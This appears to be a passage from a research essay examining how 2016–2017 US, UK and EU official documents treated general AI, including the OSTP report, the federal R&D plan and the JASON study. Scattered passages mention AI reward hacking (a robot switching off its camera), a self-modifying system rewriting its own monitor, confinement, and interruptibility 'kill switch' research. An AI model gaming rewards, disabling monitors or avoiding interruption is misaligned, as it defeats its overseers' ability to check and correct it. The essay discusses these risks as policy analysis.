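"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also covers scalable oversight and reward hacking, using a cleaning robot as the example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. Bostrom had more capable systems in mind, but one of his examples, a system that causes problems to earn a reward for solving them, has the same structure. Research on reward hacking in household robots might help with both kinds of system.

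The two camps largely agreed on regulation as well. The National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and high-school debating clubs, but he quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's advice to support AI safety research.

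MIRI's reaction to the finished report suggests the same conclusion. Its post quoted the whole "little impact" passage, called the result "very promising", described the policy recommendations on AGI as "reasonable" and stated no disagreement. This is striking because MIRI's main concern was the danger of advanced AI, though it does not show that MIRI accepted every premise. The White House had endorsed research on long-term capabilities, which was most of what Soares had asked for, and a small non-profit had little to gain by disputing the rest.

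In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) objected to the White House report's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He expected that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also feared that wealth would buy larger artificial brains, which would bring more wealth, until natural humans could no longer follow the most important policy discussions. He thought the report's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency.

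Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. Present-day concerns would justify part of this. The council, for example, recommended transparency where state and local governments use federal grants to buy AI for consequential decisions about individuals. But extending the right to every advanced private or military system makes much more sense if those systems might transform society.

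He conceded that openness could also teach malicious people how to build dangerous AI. He therefore wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, with an effort similar to the one it devotes to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such an effort would be excessive for translation software, and it would be wasteful unless the fears are justified. The council could reply that there was nothing yet to detect, but that reply depends on General AI being far away.

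The pace of research is a less obvious exception, and probably a more important one. The National Science and Technology Council recommended giving priority to basic and long-term AI research, and expected a significant increase in funding to bring "faster progress on AI". Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. Faster progress is good if the fears about superintelligence are unjustified, but if they are justified, general research funding also brings the danger closer, and what matters is whether safety research keeps ahead. Two governments with different beliefs about superintelligence could therefore both fund AI and AI safety but divide the money quite differently.

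Competition raises the same difficulty. Soares of MIRI suggested that in the long term governments should encourage AI designers to cooperate, perhaps through multinational projects, so that they don't race each other. An official who saw no special danger would have less reason to discourage competition. The council recommended exchanging information and collaborating on research with other countries, but not as a way to prevent a race.

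Manuel Beltran of Boeing drew the sharpest line between narrow and general systems. He thought the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident and did not want anyone to impede it, but he saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in an AGI. He asked only for long-term engagement on the ethics of pursuing one, but extending his distinction leads to separate rules for AGI projects, like the review board and the treaty that Posner and Wilson had already proposed.

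The premise therefore holds up well for technical safety research and for the decision not to regulate AI research broadly in 2016, but much less well for detection, competition and the pace of progress. "Almost exactly the same" was too strong, and the sooner one expected General AI, the less accurate it was.

### Does handling present risks prepare for later ones?

There is a good practical case for starting with present risks, because the work would still be useful if more capable machines arrived. Agencies that deal with present risks have to recruit technical staff and learn how to test complicated software. The National Science and Technology Council also wanted AI developers to learn from the builders of aircraft, power plants and bridges, who have long experience of managing risk and gathering evidence that a system is safe.

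It is unclear how much of this would carry over to AGI. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was extensive testing. He said that because AI algorithms are so opaque, developers should write a long list of bad things that could happen and design tests to rule each one out. Andrew Critch, in a response that MIRI reproduced, explained why this might fail for AGI. A powerful reasoning system could get around its constraints in ways that would look creative to a person, so they might well be missing from any list. He wrote that building something to see what happens was useful in the machine learning of the day but reckless for a superintelligent machine, because even the test could be dangerous. He wanted researchers to develop a theory that would let them reason about such a machine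 before anyone ran it.

If Critch was right, the second half of the premise, research on longer-term capabilities, matters far more than the first, but the 23 recommendations do little to secure that research. One is to prioritise basic and long-term AI research in general, and another is for professionals to work towards a mature field of safety engineering. Neither is specifically about the safety of General AI, though a companion research plan addressed long-term safety. The HuffPost commentator regretted that there was not yet a robust programme of research and regulation on long-term risks.

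Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, made a different criticism of the report. They wanted governments to decide what kind of society AI should serve and to plan for it, and they found no such long-term strategy in the report. "We need a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics," they wrote. Their concerns were dignity, responsibility and the influence of private companies, and their assessment of the American approach does not depend on superintelligence. But their criticism also applies to the hope that a government that solves present problems one at a time will be ready for the larger ones.

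The committee also stated its conclusion in a milder form, that concerns about harmful superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy. This is much easier to accept, since a concern can influence policy a good deal without being its main driver. The stronger "little impact" sentence attracted more notice. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* quoted it on the day of release. Bundy praised the report because it "wisely ignores" the singularity, although the committee had asked for "some attention" to the possibility. The HuffPost commentator found even this puzzling, because an outcome that might be all or nothing seemed to call for more.

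### Milestones on the way to General AI

General AI still received some attention. During the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could recognise progress in AI, especially signs that General AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three types.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until a single system could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. One milestone they gave was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others noticed that AI consisted of separate methods suited to different applications, and expected General AI to come from unifying them. They would look for one method to handle a group of applications that had previously needed several methods.

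Still others thought that progress depended on solving specific technical problems, and that neither broadening nor unification would be enough. They most often named transfer learning, applying what a system has learned in one task to a range of new ones. A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or even to write poetry in Russian, much faster than from scratch.

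These milestones are useful to watch, but they are unreliable signs that General AI is near. A housecleaning robot needs hands and balance as well as intelligence, while the council defined General AI by cognitive tasks alone, so a system might come close to the definition and still be unable to make a bed. Transfer learning comes in degrees, and the council did not specify how much transfer would count as a milestone. The three views also imply different amounts of warning. Gradual broadening would probably be visible for years, whereas solving a hard technical problem could make General AI possible quite suddenly.

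Three of the 23 recommendations deal with monitoring:

- Recommendation 10 asks the subcommittee to follow developments in AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and update its list as expert opinion changes.
- Recommendation 11 asks the government to monitor AI in other countries, again with milestones in mind.
- Recommendation 12 asks industry to keep the government informed of its progress, including the likelihood that it will reach milestones soon.

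The council suggested forecasting progress through regular surveys of experts, prediction markets, and analysis of patents and publications. It relied on companies to volunteer information about unpublished work, since Recommendation 12 creates no legal duty to share it. The companies closest to General AI could have the strongest reasons to withhold this information, and the council itself noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

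Monitoring is consistent with the "little impact" argument. If the same policies are right only in the near to medium term, a government has to know when that period is ending, and tracking milestones is an easy way to find out. President Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He thought General AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show when general intelligence was approaching, so that a later generation could work out what to do.

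The plan works only if the warning comes early enough. Treaties and regulatory agencies take years to set up, and the kind of research Critch wanted could take longer. The council recommended watching for milestones but did not specify how anyone should respond to one.

It is unclear whether the subcommittee ever published a report on milestones. Recommendation 10 asked it only to consider reporting to the public "when appropriate", so it could have briefed senior officials without leaving a public trace. It also had little time under Obama, who had commissioned the work and left office 100 days after the report came out. O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter from a later book, accuses the same White House office of hiding the Obama-era work on AI from President Trump. As evidence, it cites an official report of February 2020 that called Trump the first president to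 name AI as a research priority. The accusation is hostile and doesn't concern milestones, but it suggests that the 2016 work had little standing with the next administration.

### Passage or dedicated document?

The main text of the report has 39 numbered pages. General AI comes up chiefly in these places:

| Place | What it contains | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Covering letter | Human-level general intelligence very unlikely within 20 years | Part of a sentence |
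| Pages 7–8 | Definition, distance, intelligence explosion, policy conclusion | One page |
| Pages 23–24 | Forecasts, milestones, Recommendations 10 to 12 | One and a half pages, partly about AI in general |
| Page 25 | Researchers saw no clear path to General AI | Part of a sentence |

The passages on General AI come to roughly two pages, or a twentieth of the main text. The executive summary, the conclusion and the 23 recommendations do not mention General AI. The three recommendations on monitoring relate to it only because the preceding paragraphs explain what the milestones are for. The rest of the report covers subjects such as jobs, fairness, education, weapons, cars and drones.

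This passage is about as long as what Beckstead and Ord wrote, but in a much longer document. It is still far more than a passing mention, because the council defined AGI, judged how soon it might come, decided how much it should influence policy and recommended a way to watch for it. The passage is unusually complete for one on AGI, and it had an interagency committee's agreement.

That agreement makes the treatment of AGI more official than in the four earlier texts, none of which committed a government to a policy on the danger. Examining a danger and deciding that it should have little effect on policy is itself a policy. But the report is still not a dedicated document, which would need AGI as its main subject. It meets the strict readings of "official", "report" and "AGI", but it counts against the claim only if "specifically" includes a passage in a broader text and "the mid-2010s"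 extends beyond the end of 2015.

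## Government advice on AGI research: the federal research plan and the JASON study

The White House policy report of October 2016 treated AGI mainly as a distant danger to watch for. In two other American documents, published between October 2016 and January 2017, officials and their scientific advisers considered AGI as something the government might fund. One is a research plan that the White House released with the policy report. The other is a study for the Department of Defense with "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, which makes it the strongest candidate so far for a document dedicated to AGI.

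### General AI in the federal research plan

The research plan is the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). On 15 June 2016, the council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI assigned the plan to the subcommittee that coordinates federal research on computing. That subcommittee formed a task force with members from the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency, NASA, the Pentagon and other agencies. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence agencies' research fund, led the task force. The plan's covering letter is dated 13 October, so the task force had about four months.

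The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force wanted such money to go to work that companies would neglect. Companies fund research that they expect to pay off soon, and they seldom capture the full value of basic knowledge that anyone can use. On this reasoning, public money is better spent on a distant goal than on one that industry is already pursuing.

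General AI fits that description well. The task force wrote that virtually all progress had been in narrow AI, with "little progress" in general AI. But it also thought the field might be at the start of a third wave. In the first wave, programmers wrote rules by hand from what human experts told them. In the second, which began in the 2000s, programs learned from large amounts of data. Third-wave systems would explain their conclusions and apply what they had learned to new kinds of task. The policy report was less hopeful, describing a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

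The main passage on general AI is a single paragraph headed "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence", one of nine topics under the plan's first strategy, long-term investment. The task force described the goal as systems that are as flexible and versatile as people in "a broad range of cognitive domains", such as language, planning, perception, learning, creativity and reasoning. "A broad range" is slightly weaker than the "full range of cognitive tasks" in the policy report, but the idea is the same.

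The task force gave as examples of narrow AI IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Se-dol at Go. It reported that most researchers thought general systems were decades away, though there was no consensus, and that developing them would take "a long-term sustained research effort".

The paragraph doesn't specify a budget, a preferred method or an agency to do the work. In a neighbouring paragraph, the task force admitted that nobody understood well whether AI algorithms could produce human-like solutions at all, and it asked for theoretical work on that question. The government was therefore to pursue general AI without knowing whether anyone could build it, which is normal for basic research. The task force noted that the foundations of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent successes, went back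 to the 1960s and took more than thirty years to produce results.

The two documents were released together and used the same estimate to support different conclusions. The policy report argued that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on policy because general AI was "decades away", while the research plan treated that distance as a reason to start research early and keep funding it. The conclusions are compatible, since the policy report also recommended long-term research. But the task force never discussed whether the government should want general AI, a question Manuel Beltran of Boeing had raised in his comment to the White House that summer. Critics returned to the question later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made fifteen suggestions in its *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, a submission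 on updating the plan. The first was to be cautious about research that could lead to "general purpose" or "human-like" AI.

### Long-term safety and self-modifying systems

In the plan's fourth strategy, on safety and security, the National Science and Technology Council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in environments with too many possible states to test. Systems that keep learning after release may behave in ways nobody predicted. Programmers find it difficult to translate human goals into computer instructions, so a system's goals may differ from the ones they intended. People's responses to a system can also affect its safety. All four reasons apply to narrow systems as well as general ones.

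The last topic under this strategy, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", goes further. Value alignment means getting a system's aims to match those of the people it serves. The passage has only two sentences and fewer than a hundred words. It begins with the premise that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself and no human programmer is involved. The task force called for research on four ways to keep such systems safe:

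1. Self-monitoring architectures, which would check that a system's behaviour is still consistent with its designers' original goals.
2. Confinement strategies, which would prevent the release of a system while people are evaluating it.
3. Value learning, by which a system would infer the values, goals or intentions of its users.
4. Value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification".

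The list makes sense as a response to the difficulty of testing a program that rewrites itself. Engineers normally test a program before releasing it and assume that the released program is the one they tested. That assumption fails if the program rewrites itself, because nobody may have examined the version in use a year later. Confinement protects people only until the program is released. Monitoring continues after release, but a system that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite the monitor, unless the designers put the monitor out of its reach.

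Monitoring has another weakness, which follows from the task force's account of misstated goals. If the designers stated the goals badly, a monitor that holds the system to them will preserve the mistake. Value learning is meant to avoid this by having the system learn from evidence what people want, so that it could correct an early error.

Value learning appears to conflict with the fourth item, because a system that learns values must be able to revise them, whereas a framework that resists modification is supposed to keep them fixed. The likely solution is to fix the learning procedure and let its results vary. Proving that a procedure survives any number of rewrites is a hard mathematical problem, and "provably" set a much higher standard than the testing Andrew Moore had recommended at the Pittsburgh workshop. That standard was close to the theory Andrew Critch had wanted before anyone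 ran a superintelligent machine.

In its footnotes on AI safety, the task force cited Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, along with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and two other papers. Under the third strategy, on ethics and law, it quoted the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. Federal officials had therefore read the literature on AGI risk by the autumn of 2016 and taken research topics from it, but they left out its forecasts. The passage on self-modifying systems doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or how fast such a system might improve.

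The passage on self-improvement does not mention general AI either. Self-improvement is the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion, but a narrow program could in principle rewrite its own code and stay narrow. The passage therefore counts as being about AGI only if the term is read loosely enough to include related ideas. On a strict reading, only the paragraph on general-purpose AI counts.

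### What the 2019 update kept and added

The Trump administration revised the plan in 2019, well after the wide cut-off, but the revision helps show whether the two passages were particular to one administration. A committee of senior officials began work in September 2018 by asking the public which parts to change. Nearly 50 people and organisations replied, and none wanted to remove any of the seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reprints the original wording of those strategies, with new material in shaded boxes above each one.

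The 2019 plan again places general-purpose AI decades away and lists the same four research topics on self-modifying systems. This is fairly weak evidence that officials still agreed with both passages, because they kept nearly all the old wording and warned that some details might be out of date. The new boxes are more informative. In the one on long-term investment, the council wrote that the government must continue to support fundamental research "to strive toward the long-term goal of general-purpose AI". General AI had been an ambition of researchers in 2016, and by 2019 the government had made it a goal of its own spending, at least in a research plan.

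In the new text on safety, the council asked for methods to make the creation, evaluation, deployment and "containment" of AI safe, and for those methods to keep pace with more powerful systems. It did not discuss self-improvement again. It also admitted that technical solutions to several newly discovered weaknesses remained elusive, but these were practical weaknesses, such as attackers corrupting the data a system learns from.

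The council called the 2016 work "prescient" and built openly on it, which seems inconsistent with O'Reilly's accusation that the White House science office had hidden it. The plan's limits also stayed the same. In 2016 the task force wrote that it was not setting policy on the research or use of AI, or research agendas for individual agencies, and in 2019 the council repeated that it was recommending no policy or regulation.

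### JASON and its commission

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, mostly on sensitive subjects. The Pentagon's office for research and engineering sponsored its study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. According to the Beyond Search blog post *Artificial Intelligence: The JASON Report* (2017), the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that handles JASON's reports, prepared the 70-page study.

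The department wanted advice because it saw AI as the main technology behind its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to regain a military advantage over rivals of nearly equal strength. JASON looked only at unclassified basic research. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes JASON's members as writing that nobody had briefed them on the department's own development programmes and that most of their briefings came from academics. The study therefore provides no evidence about secret work on AGI.

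### What JASON meant by AGI

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* defines AGI as a research area within AI that aims to build a machine able to succeed at "any task that a human might do". It distinguishes AGI, which "seeks general cognitive abilities", from ordinary AI, which focuses on specific tasks. JASON added that the area was small in both researchers and funding, and that futurists, science fiction writers and the public gave it attention out of proportion to its size and success.

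JASON's phrase "any task that a human might do" is broader than the White House definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, though JASON's next sentence, about cognitive abilities, narrows it again. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists reported in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) that the JASON scientists also associated AGI with a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose. A machine that could answer questions in every field but had no goals beyond answering the current question would count as General AI under the White House definition, but it would lack something that JASON thought essential.

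JASON's argument about weapons relied on the idea of purpose. The Pentagon used the word "autonomy" for machines that operate without a person at the controls, and JASON objected that the word had two meanings. It can mean freedom of will or action, which people have and an AGI would have. It can also mean following rules, perhaps very complicated ones, in response to what sensors detect, which is closer to "automatic". The armed forces had many machines of this second kind, such as the uncrewed X-47B aircraft and an uncrewed vessel designed to track submarines. JASON wrote that such systems were "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the sense of AGI, the ability to set independent goals. It worried that the phrase "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public further.

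The distinction is sound, but the claim about steps is harder to defend, because work on one property can contribute to a different one. Better perception and planning would make an uncrewed ship more useful, and an AGI would need both. JASON observed that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI. This may mean only that people stop calling a task a sign of general intelligence once a machine can do it, which has no bearing on whether AI was progressing toward AGI. But if it means that ordinary AI was gradually acquiring abilities people had expected only from AGI, then narrow work was a step toward AGI.

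### No revolution in AGI

The scientists wrote that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of multi-layer neural networks had "jolted" the field of AI since 2010, and that many programs now did particular tasks better than people usually do. But they found no comparable advance in AGI. In their view, AlphaGo's victory did not show a breakthrough in general machine cognition, because a neural network learns to give a suitable output for each input. The Motherboard reporter compared this to a dog that sits on command without having decided to sit.

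This is good evidence about the state of research in 2016 but poorer evidence about the future, partly because the revolution in neural networks had been "unforeseen". If specialists had failed to anticipate that, the Pentagon could not infer much about the next ten years from the lack of a revolution in AGI in 2016. JASON mostly respected this limit and left the possibility open, writing that AGI would obviously matter to the department "if it were to advance significantly".

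JASON made a narrower claim than journalists reported. In the quoted passage, it answered Elon Musk's remark that AI was the biggest existential threat by saying that such fears came from "dire predictions about one small area" called AGI, and did not match the most rapidly advancing directions of research. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* and the Motherboard headline both suggest a finding that AI could never endanger humanity. But a field that is small and slow today can become dangerous later, as Beckstead and Ord had argued in general terms. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He told Motherboard that the urgent problem was an arms race in autonomous weapons, which he wanted a treaty to prevent.

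JASON's main safety worry was about the narrow systems already in use. It complained that researchers had neglected what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and the ability to find and fix faults. It called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate", which leaves people with little intuition about how they will fail. That could keep the armed forces from using them, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to be accountable for mistakes.

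### A "modest" portfolio

In the third of its six recommendations, JASON advised that the department's portfolio in AGI "should be modest" and should reflect that AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". The scientists thought human augmentation, the use of AI to help people do their work, was much more promising and deserved significant support. They did not recommend a funding amount for either.

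The JASON study recommended that the Pentagon keep a "modest" investment in AGI research. Under its first recommendation, a group of knowledgeable staff would track the fastest-moving parts of AI and invest in them. If AGI had begun to advance quickly, that recommendation would have justified spending more on it.

This rule is nearly the opposite of the one in the federal research plan. Both groups believed that AGI was making little progress. The White House task force wanted public money to go where industry would not invest, so it treated slow progress towards a valuable goal as a reason for funding. JASON drew the opposite conclusion because it wanted the Pentagon to fund fields that were already succeeding. JASON's rule suits a department that has to prepare for wars, and a small field without good ideas may be unable to use a large budget well. But the rule favours fields that have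 already had their breakthroughs. A funder who had applied it consistently would probably have given little to neural networks during much of the long period before they worked.

U.S. official advice on AGI research did not amount to a single policy. The federal research plan called for sustained effort, and three months later the JASON study warned the largest department not to spend much. The two pieces of advice were compatible because the task force had left individual agencies free to follow their own missions.

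### The two documents against the claim

| Part of the claim | Federal research plan | JASON study |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Strict: officials wrote it and the White House released it | Loose: the Pentagon commissioned it from outside scientists |
| Report or regulation | Loose: a strategy | Strict: a finished, published report |
| Specifically | Loose: about a page in roughly forty | Disputed: in the title, but in only one of six recommendations |
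| AGI | Strict: "general AI" | Strict: the term itself |
| By the mid-2010s | Wide cut-off only | Wide cut-off only |

The Pentagon was JASON's client, but Aftergood told Motherboard that JASON's reports are "purely advisory" and "do not set policy or determine DoD choices", though officials value them and they are often influential. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department reads and carefully considers all of JASON's recommendations when it decides on research investments, but did not say that it had accepted this one. The study therefore has roughly the same standing as Lighthill's survey.

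The hardest question is whether the study is *specifically* about AGI. Its title names AGI alongside AI, which is some evidence that it is, but the contents give AGI a much smaller share. According to *Research on AI for DoD*, a web page about the study, the scientists also discussed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, several kinds of statistical model, question answering, machine translation and robotics. Five of the six recommendations concern fast-moving research, engineering standards, data, computing resources and small embedded devices, and the remaining one, the third, covers both AGI and human augmentation. JASON wrote that human-like AI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission", which explains the imbalance. The study does not count as a dedicated document, because AGI is not its main subject. Someone who thinks naming AGI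 in the title is enough would disagree, and that view is not absurd under the definition.

The JASON study's number, JSR-16-Task-003, suggests that the Pentagon assigned the work in 2016, which is after the strict cut-off. The study does meet the wide cut-off of 31 January 2017. A transcript of JASON's recommendations has that day as its start date, but Aftergood had described the study and linked to it on 11 January, so the public could read it at least twenty days before the deadline.

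Although the JASON study has AGI in its title, it is therefore no stronger a counterexample than the documents that don't. Counting it means accepting a commissioned study as official, treating the end of January 2017 as the mid-2010s, and either reading "specifically" loosely or giving the title great weight. Counting the White House policy report takes fewer concessions, and Beckstead and Ord's chapter came out more than two years before the JASON study.

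## Parliaments and international bodies in 2016 and 2017: drafts, inquiries and adopted texts

While White House staff were preparing their report on AI in 2016, committees of the British House of Commons and the European Parliament were also working on the subject. Both published texts that mention machines at least as intelligent as people. A legislature produces several kinds of document before reaching a decision, so a quotation from "a parliamentary report" may represent the position of a whole parliament or only the opinion of one witness.

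### Evidence, drafts, resolutions and replies

A committee that opens an inquiry invites outsiders to send written evidence and questions some of them in person. Publishing this evidence doesn't mean the committee agrees with it. The committee then writes a report, which its members agree on and are responsible for, although the full chamber may never vote on it. In some legislatures, a committee can also propose a resolution, which remains a draft motion that other members can try to amend until the chamber votes. If a majority adopts it, it becomes the legislature's position. None of these documents commits the government, which gives its own view in a reply.

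Karran (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, addressed the topics of the Commons inquiry on behalf of a group called Transpolitica. In its report, the committee quoted Transpolitica's definition of AI as intelligent software that "specializes in a single area or task", and offered it as a loose description of AI at the time. The definition excludes AGI, which would not specialise in a single area.

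Drafts are the easiest of these documents to misread because they are written in the name of the body that is supposed to adopt them. The motion in the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) opens with the words "The European Parliament" and lists that body's reasons and requests. But the Parliament had not voted on any of it when the draft came out on 31 May 2016. The text came from Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur (the member responsible for drafting it), and the report number was still a row of zeros.

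A Commons committee's report and an adopted resolution are both official in the strict sense, because a parliament issues them in its own name. Drafts and evidence are official only in a loose sense. A literal reading of "government report" could exclude the Commons report too, since the committee examines the government's work and does not speak for ministers.

### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government was unable to produce one. This led to the inquiry behind the committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The government's failure to produce a statement suggests that British officials had no study of AGI to hand, because they could have cited it. The evidence is weak, though, since officials may have a study without basing any policy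 on it. The Government Office for Science had published Beckstead and Ord's chapter in November 2014.

The committee opened its inquiry in March 2016 and asked about jobs and skills, the economic use of AI, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. None of the questions mentioned general intelligence, though the last was broad enough to include it. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind in London.

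The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists joint written evidence from specialists in AGI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. Huw Price of Cambridge also wrote to the committee, which cited him and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, when it stated that nobody had yet developed general AI.

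Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main centres for the study of AGI risk, answered the committee's questions in person. In its chapter on ethics and law, the committee used him as an expert on existing technology and quoted him on three points, all about narrow systems: that nobody really knew how AlphaGo had played better than the best human Go player, that AI systems should make decisions in a meaningfully transparent way, and that AI in healthcare could improve treatment but would reduce privacy.

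The committee introduced general AI near the start of its report by citing Alan Turing's hope, in a 1950 paper, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to a definition of AGI. It noted that machines still did not, and described existing AI as narrow and specific. The committee took some of this account from a 2015 lecture by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, "Human-level AI: Is it Looming or Illusory?", which it used mainly to show the limits of current systems.

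The committee discussed general AI in a paragraph on translation. It wrote that machines had become better at translating but did not comprehend the meaning of the language they translated, which would require general AI "akin to human intelligence". It reported a continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might be achieved. The paragraph ended with a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever".

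The paragraph addresses AGI, though very briefly, by giving a rough definition and describing the debate about its arrival. The committee took no side in that debate. Unlike the White House report, it did not estimate a date, and it did not decide how much the possibility of AGI should influence policy.

Some research relevant to AGI appears later under "verification and validation", the task of checking that a system works as intended. The committee reported that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid interruption. Bostrom had recommended this topic to the White House. The committee also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It presented both as part of making AI safe and reliable in general, and did not mention in that section that some researchers valued the work as preparation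 for AGI.

The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would identify principles to govern the technology, advise the government and encourage public discussion. The commission could have taken up AGI, but the committee did not mention this in its summary. The summary's other proposals concerned digital skills and a national strategy for robotics. The committee considered it too soon for sector-wide regulation, according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*. Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, told reporters that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, but added that science fiction was slowly becoming fact (UKTN, 2016).

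The government had been reluctant to describe its own role. In its first written evidence, it listed experts and institutions that were discussing the effects of AI but left itself out. When the committee asked again, the government replied that it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". Its formal response to the report came out on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page, about two weeks before the wide cut-off.

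A day later, the Royal Society (2017) published a reaction from Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a project on data governance. They welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation" for technologies like AI and machine learning. Their examples of data-driven technology were phones, smart meters and toys. The committee's summary contains no recommendation on AGI, so the government had no main proposal on AGI to accept or reject.

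The UK government does not reply to every official study, so ministers' silence on AGI is poor evidence that no public body had studied it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave the example of *The Future of Work*, published in 2014 by the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a body sponsored by a government department. The report considered several scenarios for a more automated future. The government does not formally respond to the Commission's reports and gave no sign of having engaged with this one. In July 2016 the government announced that the Commission would close.

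### The European draft of May 2016

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group in 2015 to draw up civil law rules for robotics, according to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. The main legal issue was who should pay when a robot causes harm. The group began work before the strict cut-off, but its draft came out five months after it.

A European Parliament resolution starts with recitals, which begin with "whereas" and give reasons, and then has numbered paragraphs that state views and make requests. Delvaux's draft has 25 recitals, on subjects from Frankenstein's monster to sales of industrial robots. In recital I, she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that, if people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps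 its ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

The White House report later that year said AGI was at least decades away, while Delvaux wrote that machines might overtake people within a few decades. The first statement encourages officials to wait and the second to prepare, though both would be true if such a machine arrived in thirty years.

The warning in Recital I is about AI in general, but Delvaux's requests were narrower. She wanted a register of advanced robots, common technical standards, a European agency, and rules on liability, driverless cars, medical robots and care robots. Her definition of a smart robot requires a physical support and makes the ability to learn optional. The definition and the register therefore cover machines with bodies, not an AGI that runs only as software on a server.

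The background research also dealt mostly with technology that already existed or was close to the market. The National Law Review, a legal news site, traces the resolution to reports by RoboLaw, an earlier project on the law of robotics. In June 2016 the Parliament's researchers published an expert study on "cyber-physical systems", which are networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world, such as automated cars and drones. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), the study raised risks concerning employment, privacy, safety and civil liability.

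### How members rewrote the warning

Members of the Parliament then proposed changes. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a collection of 132 amendments dated 26 October, contains five to recital I:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg wanted to delete it.
- Axel Voss wanted to keep the forecast but cut the words about control and survival.
- Angel Dzhambazki wanted the danger to arise "at some future point", and only if people did not monitor AI closely.
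- Notis Marias wanted to add that AI might surpass people "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself wanted to replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".

The committee removed the reference to a danger to humanity, although three of the five proposals had kept it. The recital in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, mentions only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording combines Delvaux's vaguer date with Voss's cut. The full chamber adopted the same words on 16 February in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

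The table compares the draft with the adopted text on the points closest to AGI.

| Subject | Draft, 31 May 2016 | Adopted text, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
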